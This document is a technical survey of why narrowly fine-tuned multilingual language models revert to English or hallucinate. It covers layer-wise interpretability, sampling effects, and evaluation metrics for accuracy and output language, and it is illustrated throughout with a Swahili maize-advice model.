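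The ratio excludes wrong answers, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to switch to English when it makes something up. Five of the six languages are European and have much in common with English, and none is as scarce in pretraining text as Swahili. Rahmati and colleagues used a single learning rate, chosen for the English task, and acknowledge that a lower one might have reduced the bias.

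The maize team's tuning corresponds to the last column of the table, since its examples and its users' questions are in the same language.

### Drift to English under reinforcement learning

A model can revert to its dominant language even when it is trained in another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this failure, called cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated school mathematics problems into five languages and trained three small models on them by reinforcement learning. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and software checked the final answers. Training then raised the probability of the solutions that scored better than the rest, regardless of the language they were written in.

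The table gives the share of words in the target language in the models' written solutions, before and after training.

| Training and test language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
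| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, switched to English in every case. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the pattern in the other two models to the amount of pretraining text in each language, with Thai and Ukrainian most at risk. The table supports this only loosely, because Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the reverse.

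The difficulty of the problems also affected how much Korean the model wrote. After 2,000 steps on the Korean school problems, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, that share was 14.5% after the same number of steps. Accuracy on a separate set of competition problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

Switching to English helped in these runs. In the Ukrainian run, Llama's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, most sharply during the 150 steps in which it switched to English. While exploring, a model sometimes writes part of a solution in English. If those attempts succeed more often, training makes English more probable, and the next batch contains more of it. Here, weaker ability in the target language contributed to reversion. In Takase and Honda's result for Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, answering in English added barely one point on Swahili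 mathematics, but that model had not been trained for reward.

Instruction tuning on Swahili answers lacks this mechanism, so the maize team would face this kind of collapse only if it added reinforcement learning that scored answers regardless of language.

### A model that would not reason in English

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by reverting to its dominant language. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned four models to reason in Greek. The models are not small, with 21 to 36 billion parameters in total, but each uses only about 4 billion per token, so running one takes about as much compute as running a small model. The results concern reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer.

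The researchers counted a trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. Before tuning, none of the 1,000 traces that one model wrote for Greek questions met that threshold. Most mixed Greek and Latin letters around an English framework. After tuning, about 98% were in Greek.

An early version of one model, Qwen3.6, was trained on reasoning examples that pushed it only towards Greek. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told it to reason in English about 1,000 Greek questions, it wrote 98.7% of its traces in Greek and mixed languages in the rest. It could still reason in English, since 99.3% of its traces for English questions were in English, but it no longer followed instructions about which language to reason in.

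To fix this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models on language-matched examples, pairing each Greek problem and its Greek trace with the English originals. When instructed to reason in English, Qwen3.6 then did so on 44.8% of Greek questions, and two Nemotron models did so on none. Gpt-OSS did so on 62.5%, down from 95% after one-way training. Matching therefore partly fixed the problem in one model family, although every matched model followed the language of the question when it had no instruction to do otherwise. Adding a reward for following the instruction brought Qwen3.6 to 53.9%, compared with 44.1% for a control trained on random rewards.

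The researchers also checked for cross-lingual collapse. They trained Qwen3.6 by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct, complete and properly formatted answers, but none for language, and 98.2% of its reasoning traces for Greek questions stayed in Greek. One possible reason is that English offered little advantage. When they compared Greek and English reasoning on the same questions in an earlier tuned version, accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, within the noise. The run was also short, and half of its ordinary prompts were in English, so a longer run on Greek alone might still cause collapse.

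### Distance from the tuning subject

The maize example assumes that a narrowly tuned model answers questions about maize in Swahili but switches to English when asked about vaccines. This assumption appears not to have been tested directly. A direct test would involve fine-tuning a model on one subject in one language, asking it questions in that language that move further and further from the subject, and recording the language of each answer. Rahmati and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same task. The Greek training data covered mathematics, medicine, logic and general conversation, so there was no single subject to move away from.

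The nearest result comes from the Korean mathematics run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. After training on school problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote 94.3% of its words in Korean on similar problems, but only 71.6% on Korean general-knowledge questions. The drop suggests an effect of distance from the training problems, but the researchers did not report the untuned model's share on the general-knowledge questions, which might have been just as low. The method also counts every word in Latin letters as English, which could lower the Korean share on general-knowledge answers because they may contain more foreign names and technical terms.

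The same experiments include untuned scores for competition mathematics, which is harder than the training problems but on the same subject. The drift did not consistently increase with this move away from the training set. Qwen's Korean share fell by 8.0 points on competition problems and by 2.4 on school problems, but Llama's Japanese share rose by 4.1 points on competition problems and fell by 0.6 on school problems.

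Changes in the form of the prompt or output provide some indirect evidence about when models revert. The Finnish model in *Got Compute, but No Data* tended to mix English and Finnish when asked for JSON or XML output. In Marchisio and colleagues' tests with English prompts that named another language, the finished Command R passed 89.7% of the time on everyday user prompts and 39.0% on complex ones. Prompt length did not explain the gap. When prompts were in the target language, however, the type of prompt made little difference.

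The link between a distant subject and an English answer is therefore an inference from practice and from these related results. It is plausible because the base model tends strongly towards English, and that tendency should reappear if narrow tuning counteracts it less on prompts unlike those in the training set. But this premise is untested, and there is evidence that tuning affects behaviour far beyond its subject. Hewitt and colleagues' poetry model could answer requests for recipes, and the one-way Greek training overrode a direct instruction.

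The maize team can run a small version of the missing test by giving both the base model and the tuned one the vaccine question and a few dozen others on unrelated subjects. The base model would get few-shot prompts in Swahili. Some of the questions should be ones that the base model can answer in Swahili, so that the team doesn't mistake missing knowledge for an effect of distance from the fine-tuning domain. If the base model answers in English as often as the tuned one, the tuning did not cause the reversion.

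## How a model selects its output language

The maize model's answer about vaccines was correct but in the wrong language. Researchers have examined how models compute each token, layer by layer, to find out what determines the output language.

### Reading the layers as words

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. At each token position, the model holds a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. Layer j adds a correction fⱼ, which depends on the hidden states of that token and all earlier ones:

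hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

A model normally applies its output matrix W only to the final hidden state h, which gives a score, or logit, for each token. Because h has the same length at every layer, one can also apply W at an earlier layer j to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

The middle layers may hold information in a form that W reads poorly. The tuned lens compensates with a trained adjustment for each layer:

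scores = W(Mⱼhⱼ + bⱼ)

Researchers fit the matrix Mⱼ and the list bⱼ so that the scores match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at showing when the final answer becomes readable, but it can hide the intermediate steps. If a middle layer held the English word "flower" before a Chinese answer, the fitted adjustment would tend to turn it into the Chinese word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* used the plain logit lens for this reason.

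### Shared concepts, then a language

That research covered Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One kind of prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") for the model to translate into Chinese. The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could measure the probability of each version directly.

In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word's probability overtook it later and spiked in the last five layers. This pattern appeared in all three model sizes and suggests three stages. In the 70-billion-parameter model, layers 1 to 40 build a representation of the input, for example by joining the pieces of split words.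 Layers 41 to 70 determine a concept, and layers 71 to 80 express it in the target language.

Hidden states also look alike across languages in the middle of the network. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Bloom-7.1B the same questions in several languages and found cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 in its middle layers. In the late layers, the similarity between English and Arabic fell to 0.36. This drop is more informative than the high similarity in the middle layers, because hidden states for unrelated texts can also be similar.

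Anthropic researchers tested the idea in 2025 by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then altering the model's internal features. They found shared features for "opposite" and "small", and separate features that tracked the language. Swapping the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt produced a synonym in the right language each time, but the "synonym" features had to be set to about four to six times their normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, so meaning and language may be less cleanly separated in a model the size of the maize team's.

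### Objections to "thinking in English"

The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a measure of this alignment stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of the middle-layer state had no direct bearing on the next word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* concluded that the middle layers work with concepts rather than English text, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Tokenisation may also contribute to the detour through English. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word that was a single token, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English, while languages whose words were often split showed more of a detour.

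Other evidence suggests that models can share concepts across languages without relying on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared space in models that had seen no English. In Bloom-7.1B, the logit lens gave English a probability below 0.1 throughout when the prompts were in other languages. Anthropic's researchers took a middle position, that Claude's concepts are multilingual but English is the default output. They based this on the features for "large", which had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

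A more recent experiment suggests that this default appears early. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) paired a good translation by the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with a bad one of the same text. They then copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time.

Copying the layer 16 state from a successful run that translated into English switched most outputs to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the copied state conveyed the language but not the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On reading questions with four options, copying the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying an unrelated state left accuracy near chance. Copying did not switch outputs to a specific language other than English until layer 24. These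 effects appeared in the same order in two other base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The last layers thus determine the final language, although there is an earlier push towards English. The prompts that produced this English signal had asked for English, so the signal may partly reflect that request.

### Where the change of language fails

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines where language confusion arises in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and compares the model with a version tuned on multilingual conversations. On prompts in 15 languages, the average line-level pass rate was 36.5% for the original and 96.8% for the multilingual version.

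In each confused answer, researchers replaced only the token at the confusion point with the token the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. This raised the original model's average pass rate to 68.9%. Excluding English, which almost never fails, the average rose from 32.0% to 66.8%. Russian rose from 28.0% to 78.6% and Korean from 23.0% to 45.0%. Much of the reversion therefore depends on a single token, because text in one language makes more of that language likely. But nearly a third of all answers still failed, and the replacement token may have given the answer a better opening as well as changing its language.

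Nie and colleagues then applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the ten likeliest predictions in the early and middle layers, whether or not the answer later went wrong. In the last few layers, target-language tokens overtook them in successful answers, while English tokens remained dominant in confused ones.

To narrow the cause, the researchers scored individual neurons, the units inside each layer, by how much each one raised the probability of the wrong token. Most of the important neurons were in the final layers. They then set the activity of 100 neurons to zero, out of more than 450,000, and measured the share of lines in the right language across 14 languages other than English. Zeroing the neurons that appeared most often among the important ones barely changed the share (35.7% before, 35.8% after).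 Zeroing those whose importance had fallen most in the multilingual version raised it to 77.8%, and accuracy on a language-understanding test fell by only 1.5 points. The result is more valuable as evidence that late-layer activity causes the failure than as a fix, because choosing these neurons requires a multilingual version of the model, which a team could simply use instead.

### English instructions around a question in another language

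Tamo and colleagues measured how far the language of the instructions affects the language of the answer. They gave Qwen-3-32B, which is not a small model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When English instructions surrounded a question in the target language, average language consistency (the share of answers mainly in the intended language) fell from 45% to 8%, while accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. The 45% and 52% averages include prompts entirely in English, so the table compares only the five languages that appear in both conditions.

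| Language | Consistency, target-language instructions | Consistency, English instructions | Accuracy, target-language instructions | Accuracy, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.3% | 0.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| French | 0.9% | 1.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Arabic | 48.4% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Hindi | 69.1% | 14.1% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| Japanese | 52.3% | 25.0% | 43.7% | 60.9% |
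| Average | 34.2% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 60.5% |

Accuracy rose only in the three languages where the model moved towards English, which suggests that English helped. But the Arabic score of 6.4% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of those answers were probably marked wrong for their format, so the gain is larger than any difference in knowledge.

The logit lens showed that English dominated Qwen-3-32B until about layer 55, so Tamo and colleagues tuned only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B and the last two or three layers of Qwen (the paper gives both numbers). Their 2,000 training examples, as many as the maize team has, covered five business subjects in the five languages above, and each included reasoning in the language of its question. They then tested the models on 52 other subjects, again with English instructions.

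| Layers tuned | Qwen-3-32B consistency | Qwen-3-32B accuracy | Bloom-7.1B consistency | Bloom-7.1B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| Last layers | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 21.1% |
| Random layers | 98.3% | 1.7% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 33.7% |

Tuning random layers corrected Qwen's output language almost as well as tuning the last layers, but its accuracy collapsed, so for this model the choice of layers mattered mainly for preserving content. Bloom's accuracy was at or below chance both before tuning and after last-layer tuning, so there was little to preserve.

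After tuning on business questions alone, Bloom's language consistency on mathematics problems with English instructions rose from 18.4% to 99.6%. This is evidence against the idea that a change of subject is enough to make a tuned model revert to English. However, examples in five languages can teach a model to answer in the language of the question, while 2,000 examples in Swahili alone may only teach it to write Swahili.

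### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Before picking a token, the software converts each score zᵢ into a probability using a temperature T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

A lower temperature concentrates more probability on the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling then keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. The software discards the other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and uses them to draw one token at random.

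Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with five possible continuations of "the quick brown", one of them in Chinese. The limit p is 0.75.

| Token | Score | Probability, T = 1 | Chance of selection, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Chance of selection, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 36.5% | 41.8% | 55.9% | 66.0% |
| dog | 0.20 | 21.0% | 24.1% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| cube | −0.10 | 15.6% | 17.9% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
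| 狐狸 ("fox") | −0.20 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 8.4% | 0% |
| after | −0.30 | 12.8% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the top three tokens have a combined probability of only 73.1%, so the nucleus also includes the Chinese word, which has about a one-in-six chance of selection. At 0.5, the same three tokens total 84.8%, and the nucleus excludes the Chinese word.

### Entropy at confusion points

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

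H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and, with natural logarithms, 1.61 when five tokens are equally likely. Marchisio and colleagues had Command R (35 billion parameters) answer 15 Chinese prompts with 100 tokens each. English appeared in five answers, at nine confusion points. Entropy averaged 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere. The nucleus, the set of tokens the model samples from, averaged 3.56 tokens at those points and 1.61 elsewhere.

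Nine points from five answers are very few, and the sampling method guarantees part of the difference. With p at 0.75, a token with a probability of 75% or more is the only one that can be chosen. An English word that ranks second or third can therefore appear only where the distribution is fairly flat. In one example, the English word "called" ranked third, with a 22% chance of being chosen. A flat distribution can also have harmless causes, such as several good ways to continue a sentence. Away from the confusion points, the answers that contained English had slightly lower entropy than those that didn't (0.34 against 0.37), so the model was not more uncertain throughout the confused answers.

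### Why greedy decoding leaves whole answers in English

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it removes errors caused by randomly sampling a less probable one, but it cannot help when the wrong language ranks first. Suppose the maize model gives an English opening a probability of 0.6 and a Swahili one 0.4. Random sampling would start in Swahili 40% of the time, while greedy decoding would start in English every time. Each English word then makes another English word more likely.

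Results for Command R fit this account. Among its answers with every line in the right language, 86.5% had no stray English words at a temperature of 1, compared with 97.2% with greedy decoding. But when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, only 68.1% of answers had every line in the right language, both with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.3.

In a small model, even short intrusions from another language are often the top-ranked candidates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested Qwen3-8B on a translation task designed to provoke confusion. At positions where the candidates for sampling included a token in a different language from the previous one, that token ranked first 56.7% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time, so a remedy could filter the candidates and still almost always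 leave one in the right language.

### The uncertainty hypothesis

Hallucination and reversion could share a cause. When a model lacks a fact, its next-token probabilities may spread out, which may give tokens from the dominant language a larger share. The model would then invent an answer, switch to English, or both. This hypothesis combines results from separate lines of research and depends on three premises.

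One hypothesis is that missing knowledge flattens the model's next-token distribution at the point where the language changes. Kang and colleagues' results partly support this, because the blind guess they describe is spread over the answers seen in tuning. But Zucchet and colleagues' models were confidently wrong about unfamiliar people. The uncertainty can also come after the language is established. In *Ziwa Tanganyika lina kina cha mita 640*, the uncertain token is the number, which looks the same in Swahili and English and follows words that are already in Swahili. To test the hypothesis, researchers could sort questions by whether the base model can answer them, match the two groups for wording, and measure entropy at the first token of the answer and at the token that states the fact.

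It is plausible that the dominant language gains probability when the distribution flattens, because the middle layers default to English. Marchisio and colleagues suspect that rare target-language tokens are under-trained, which lets English ones through, but they did not test this. If they are right, the cause is a weak vocabulary, whether or not the model has the fact. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require a missing fact. A token's score grows with the length of its row in W, and the longest rows belong disproportionately to well-resourced languages. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were in the top 5% by length, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less-resourced scripts. This comparison groups tokens by script, so Swahili and English fall in the same group because both use Latin letters. Researchers could compare known and unknown questions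 at positions with equal entropy to test whether English tokens hold more of the probability when the fact is missing.

The nine confusion points show that the flattening and the switch occur together, but not that the flattening causes the switch. Qian and Scherrer found that the English signal appeared before the content became available, so the signal does not depend on a failed search for the answer. The specific target language appeared later, however, and missing content could still disrupt its selection.

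Models can revert even when they have the relevant knowledge. Qwen-3-32B answered 76% of the Spanish questions correctly but wrote almost none of its answers in Spanish. Some facts might be available to a model only through English, since *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) describes models that answer a question in English and fail the same one in another language. In that case, the model should produce a confident English answer rather than a flat distribution. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for single words than for whole answers.

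The maize team could test the causal premise by supplying the missing fact. It would ask a few hundred questions that the base model cannot answer in either language, once with the fact stated in Swahili in the prompt and once with an unrelated Swahili sentence of the same length. Adding any Swahili text makes a Swahili answer more likely, so the result would support the hypothesis only if the fact reduced English answers more than the unrelated sentence did.

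## Measuring accuracy and output language

A single accuracy score can't show whether the maize model never had a fact, lost it during tuning or gave it in the wrong language. To separate these causes, the team needs a baseline, several kinds of question and a record of each answer's language.

### The same questions for both models

In a sound test, the base model and the tuned model answer the same questions, and the base model's prompt includes a few solved examples. The questions fall into three groups: those inside the tuning domain, those outside it that the base model can answer, and unfamiliar ones. Every question appears once in Swahili and once in English. Two models, three groups and two languages make twelve conditions, so 100 questions per group produce 1,200 answers to grade.

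| Possible cause | What to compare | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The base model's answers in Swahili and in English | It fails in both languages |
| Forgetting | Both models' answers to questions the base model knew, accepting either language | The base model is right and the tuned model is wrong |
| A habit of guessing | Both models' answers to unfamiliar questions | The tuned model invents answers where the base model, shown how to abstain, abstains |
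| Language reversion | The language of both models' answers to Swahili questions | The tuned model answers in English more often |

The base model may fail some questions only in Swahili, perhaps one about the depth of Lake Tanganyika, and the team should record these separately. The questions about maize serve as a reference point. If the tuned model reverts to English on 2% of them but on 30% of the known questions about other subjects, and the base model does not show the same gap, distance from the tuning domain is a likely cause.

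The solved examples affect the baseline a great deal. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R Base, a 35-billion-parameter model, often translated a foreign-language instruction instead of following it. With English prompts that asked for another language, its line-level pass rate was 1.1% on the prompt alone, 20.9% with a question-and-answer template and 90.7% with one solved example. But on prompts in the target language, adding one solved example in a different language lowered the instruction-tuned Command R's pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%.

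The maize team should therefore test the tuned model twice, once as users will use it and once with the base model's prompt, which includes example questions and answers. If an answer missing from the first test returns in the second, tuning made it harder to elicit but did not erase it. Some of the examples should end in *sijui* ("I don't know"), because a base model given only confident answers will produce another one.

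To sort the questions into known and unfamiliar, the team can sample the base model's answers repeatedly, as SLiCK does, but it should then score the base model on fresh answers. Some questions enter the known group through lucky guesses, and the base model will miss a few of them on a second attempt. If the team reused the first set of answers, it would wrongly attribute those misses to tuning. Totals can also mislead, because a drop from 60 correct answers to 55 after tuning could mean that 5 right answers became wrong, or that 12 became wrong while 7 wrong answers became right. The team can distinguish these cases only by comparing the two models question by question.

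Questions about invented things are convenient unfamiliar prompts because no model can know the answer. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the core models gave a made-up answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, so the wording of a question can double the measured rate of made-up answers. Models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate of made-up answers means little without a corresponding score on questions the model should answer.

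### Correct, wrong or abstained

Graders mark each short answer as correct, wrong or abstained. Let c, w and a be the number of each, and N the total. Accuracy is c/N, but "hallucination rate" can refer to at least three fractions:

- w/N, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly
- w/(c + w), the share of attempted answers that are wrong
- w/(w + a), the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model guessed instead of abstaining

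In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models both matched the reference description of the subject in 38.8% of answers, but one abstained far more often. The last three rows are calculated from the paper's results.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrong | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 43.6% | 60.2% |
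| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 49.0% | 95.9% |

The share of attempted answers that are wrong indicates how far a user can trust an answer. To find out whether the model guesses when it lacks the knowledge, a developer needs wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

The choice of denominator can remove most of the apparent difference between two models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on 6,000 short-answer questions across 42 topics and adds a fourth grade, p, for partly correct answers. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses not graded correct, or w/(p + w + a). Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a rate of 81%.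 (The sizes of both models are unpublished.) Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. But if we count only answers graded correct or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku guessed much less often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

Jackson and colleagues also combine accuracy and errors into one index:

index = 100 × (c − w) / N

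In the index, a wrong answer cancels a correct one, and an abstention counts as zero. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. Such a model would be useless to a farmer, so accuracy should be reported alongside the index.

### Grading short answers

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA and cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. The original had 119 near-identical questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of its reference answers were wrong or disputed. Their headline score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions:

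F1 = 2 × (c/N) × (c/(c + w)) / (c/N + c/(c + w))

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't score well by answering three easy questions and declining the rest.

Haas and colleagues also found that the grading rule for numbers affects scores. When they replaced exact reference numbers with acceptable ranges on the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. For the lake question, the maize team must decide in advance whether "about 1,500 metres" counts as correct when the reference is 1,470 metres.

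To find other weak spots in an automatic grader, the researchers ran it ten times on each answer and read the answers whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with correct answers that contained extra information, numbers that were slightly off, and answers that avoided the question. One question asked how many years a television character had worked in a department. The model replied that the programme never states the exact number but that it was a very long time, which could count as either a wrong answer or an abstention.

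Simple text matching has the opposite weakness, because it can reject correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a mismatch does not establish a hallucination, since the reference list may be missing a valid answer. For example, Tanzanians call Lake Malawi *Ziwa Nyasa*, so a scorer that expects "Malawi" would mark this correct Swahili answer as wrong. This would make tuning in Swahili appear to cause forgetting.

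### Checking longer answers

A single grade is too coarse for an answer that mixes true and false statements. In claim checking, a person or a model splits the answer into short factual claims, checks each against a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports. FActScore (2023) works this way, and the HALoGEN benchmark applies a similar procedure to about 150,000 model outputs in nine domains.

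Scoring an answer by the percentage of its claims that are supported favours short answers, because an answer with one safe claim scores 100% while an answer with six supported claims out of eight scores 75%. Testers should therefore report the number of supported claims as well. Some researchers instead count the answers that contain at least one false claim, but longer answers are more likely to contain one. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of ten-claim answers will contain an error, although 95% of the claims are true.

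Models are not yet dependable fact-checkers. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, asked 14 models whether Chinese and English passages contained planted factual errors. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always answered that way would have scored 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Nearly all were much worse at locating the false words and correcting them. Web search only partly improved the results. A claim checker for the maize model should therefore work from agricultural guides the team has chosen, and a person should review a sample of its decisions.

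### Formulas for output language

Marchisio and colleagues first look for whole lines in the wrong language, then for stray words in the answers that remain. Let R be all the answers, E_L those with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W those with at least one wrong-language word. The line-level pass rate (LPR), the word-level pass rate (WPR) and their harmonic mean, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR), are

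LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The backslash means "without", and the vertical bars give the number of answers in a set. WPR leaves out answers with a line in the wrong language, so it can be misleading alone. If one of 100 answers is in Arabic and the other 99 are in English, LPR is 1%, but WPR is 100% because the one remaining answer has no stray words. LCPR is 2%, which reflects how few answers are in the right language.

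WPR is almost useless for Swahili because, in languages written in Latin script, it checks only for characters from another script. *Panda mahindi when the rains begin* contains none, so the word-level test would pass it. For languages in other scripts, such as Arabic, the test checks for lower-case English dictionary words. Marchisio and colleagues also capped answers at 100 tokens, which allows less text, and so fewer chances of an error, in languages whose words split into many tokens.

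The full formula for the CoCo-CoLa ratio of Rahmati and colleagues allows for answers that are the same in two languages. Let T be the set of correct answers in the language of the question and E the set of correct answers in any other language. Then

CoCo-CoLa = |T − E| / |T Δ E|

where T − E contains the answers found only in T, and T Δ E contains those found in exactly one of the two sets. "Dodoma", the capital of Tanzania, is correct in both Swahili and English and says nothing about which language the model chose, so the formula leaves it out. If the testers keep only questions whose answers differ, as Rahmati and colleagues did, the sets don't overlap and the formula becomes

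CoCo-CoLa = |T| / (|T| + |E|)

### Where language identifiers fail

All these measures require identifying the language of an answer. For languages with their own script, counting letters may be enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for Greek, after removing code and mathematical notation that would make a technical text look English. The method can't separate Swahili from English because they share an alphabet. The usual alternative is a trained language identifier, such as fastText, which uses words and short sequences of letters.

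Short answers contain little text for a language identifier to classify. Marchisio and colleagues applied fastText only to lines of more than four words, and removed prompts that called for a single word or phrase, a list or code. A narrowly tuned question-answering model produces many short answers, such as *Mita 1,470* ("1,470 metres"), which has one word, or "1,470", which has none. The team could ask for full sentences, or give such answers a separate "no language" label instead of classifying them as Swahili or English.

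Language identifiers struggle to tell closely related languages apart, even in full sentences. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects short sentences that are valid in two languages, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech-Slovak sentences as Czech, while fastText labelled 62% as Slovak, so two testers using different identifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same answers. Swahili also has close relatives, such as Comorian, and an identifier that mistakes Swahili for Comorian would make good answers look like language confusion. *CHALIS* also tested Russian, Ukrainian and other Cyrillic text rewritten in Latin letters, and three of the four identifiers recognised none of it.

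Names can mislead a language identifier when little else in the text marks the language. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, found that a Serbian article about Croatia could receive the wrong label because of the country's name. In a sample of errors on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian parliamentary speeches, they attributed 6.1% to names and 20.5% to shared vocabulary. The previous version of their identifier also mislabelled code and broken characters as human languages, because it had no category for anything else. Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, became a "trash bin" for such text. The new version has a "not a language" label.

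Labelling single words is even harder. In *TurEngMix* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen often mislabelled English loanwords with Turkish endings, such as *entryden* ("from the entry"), as ordinary Turkish words, and names with Turkish endings as mixed language. Swahili speakers similarly attach prefixes to English verbs, as in *kudownload* ("to download"), and a competent writer may well choose that word.

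Even an accurate identifier can give a poor estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are in English, and the identifier catches all of them but also mislabels 2% of the Swahili answers as English. It will report about 30 English answers, about 20 of them wrongly. Fedorova and colleagues cite a severe case from web data, in which an identifier scored 98% on benchmark text, but for a typical language only 5% of the web text it collected was in that language. The maize team can avoid this by having a Swahili speaker read every answer the identifier flags and a sample of those it passes.

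### A worked example

Suppose the team gives the tuned model 100 Swahili prompts outside the maize domain, and a Swahili speaker grades each answer for accuracy and language. The results in this example are invented.

| | In Swahili | In English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Abstained | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The same 100 answers produce very different headline figures.

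| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Accuracy in any language | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Accuracy when only Swahili counts | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| CoCo-CoLa ratio | 40 / 55 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, as a share of all prompts | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 35 / 90 | 39% |
| Wrong, as a share of prompts not answered correctly | 35 / 45 | 78% |

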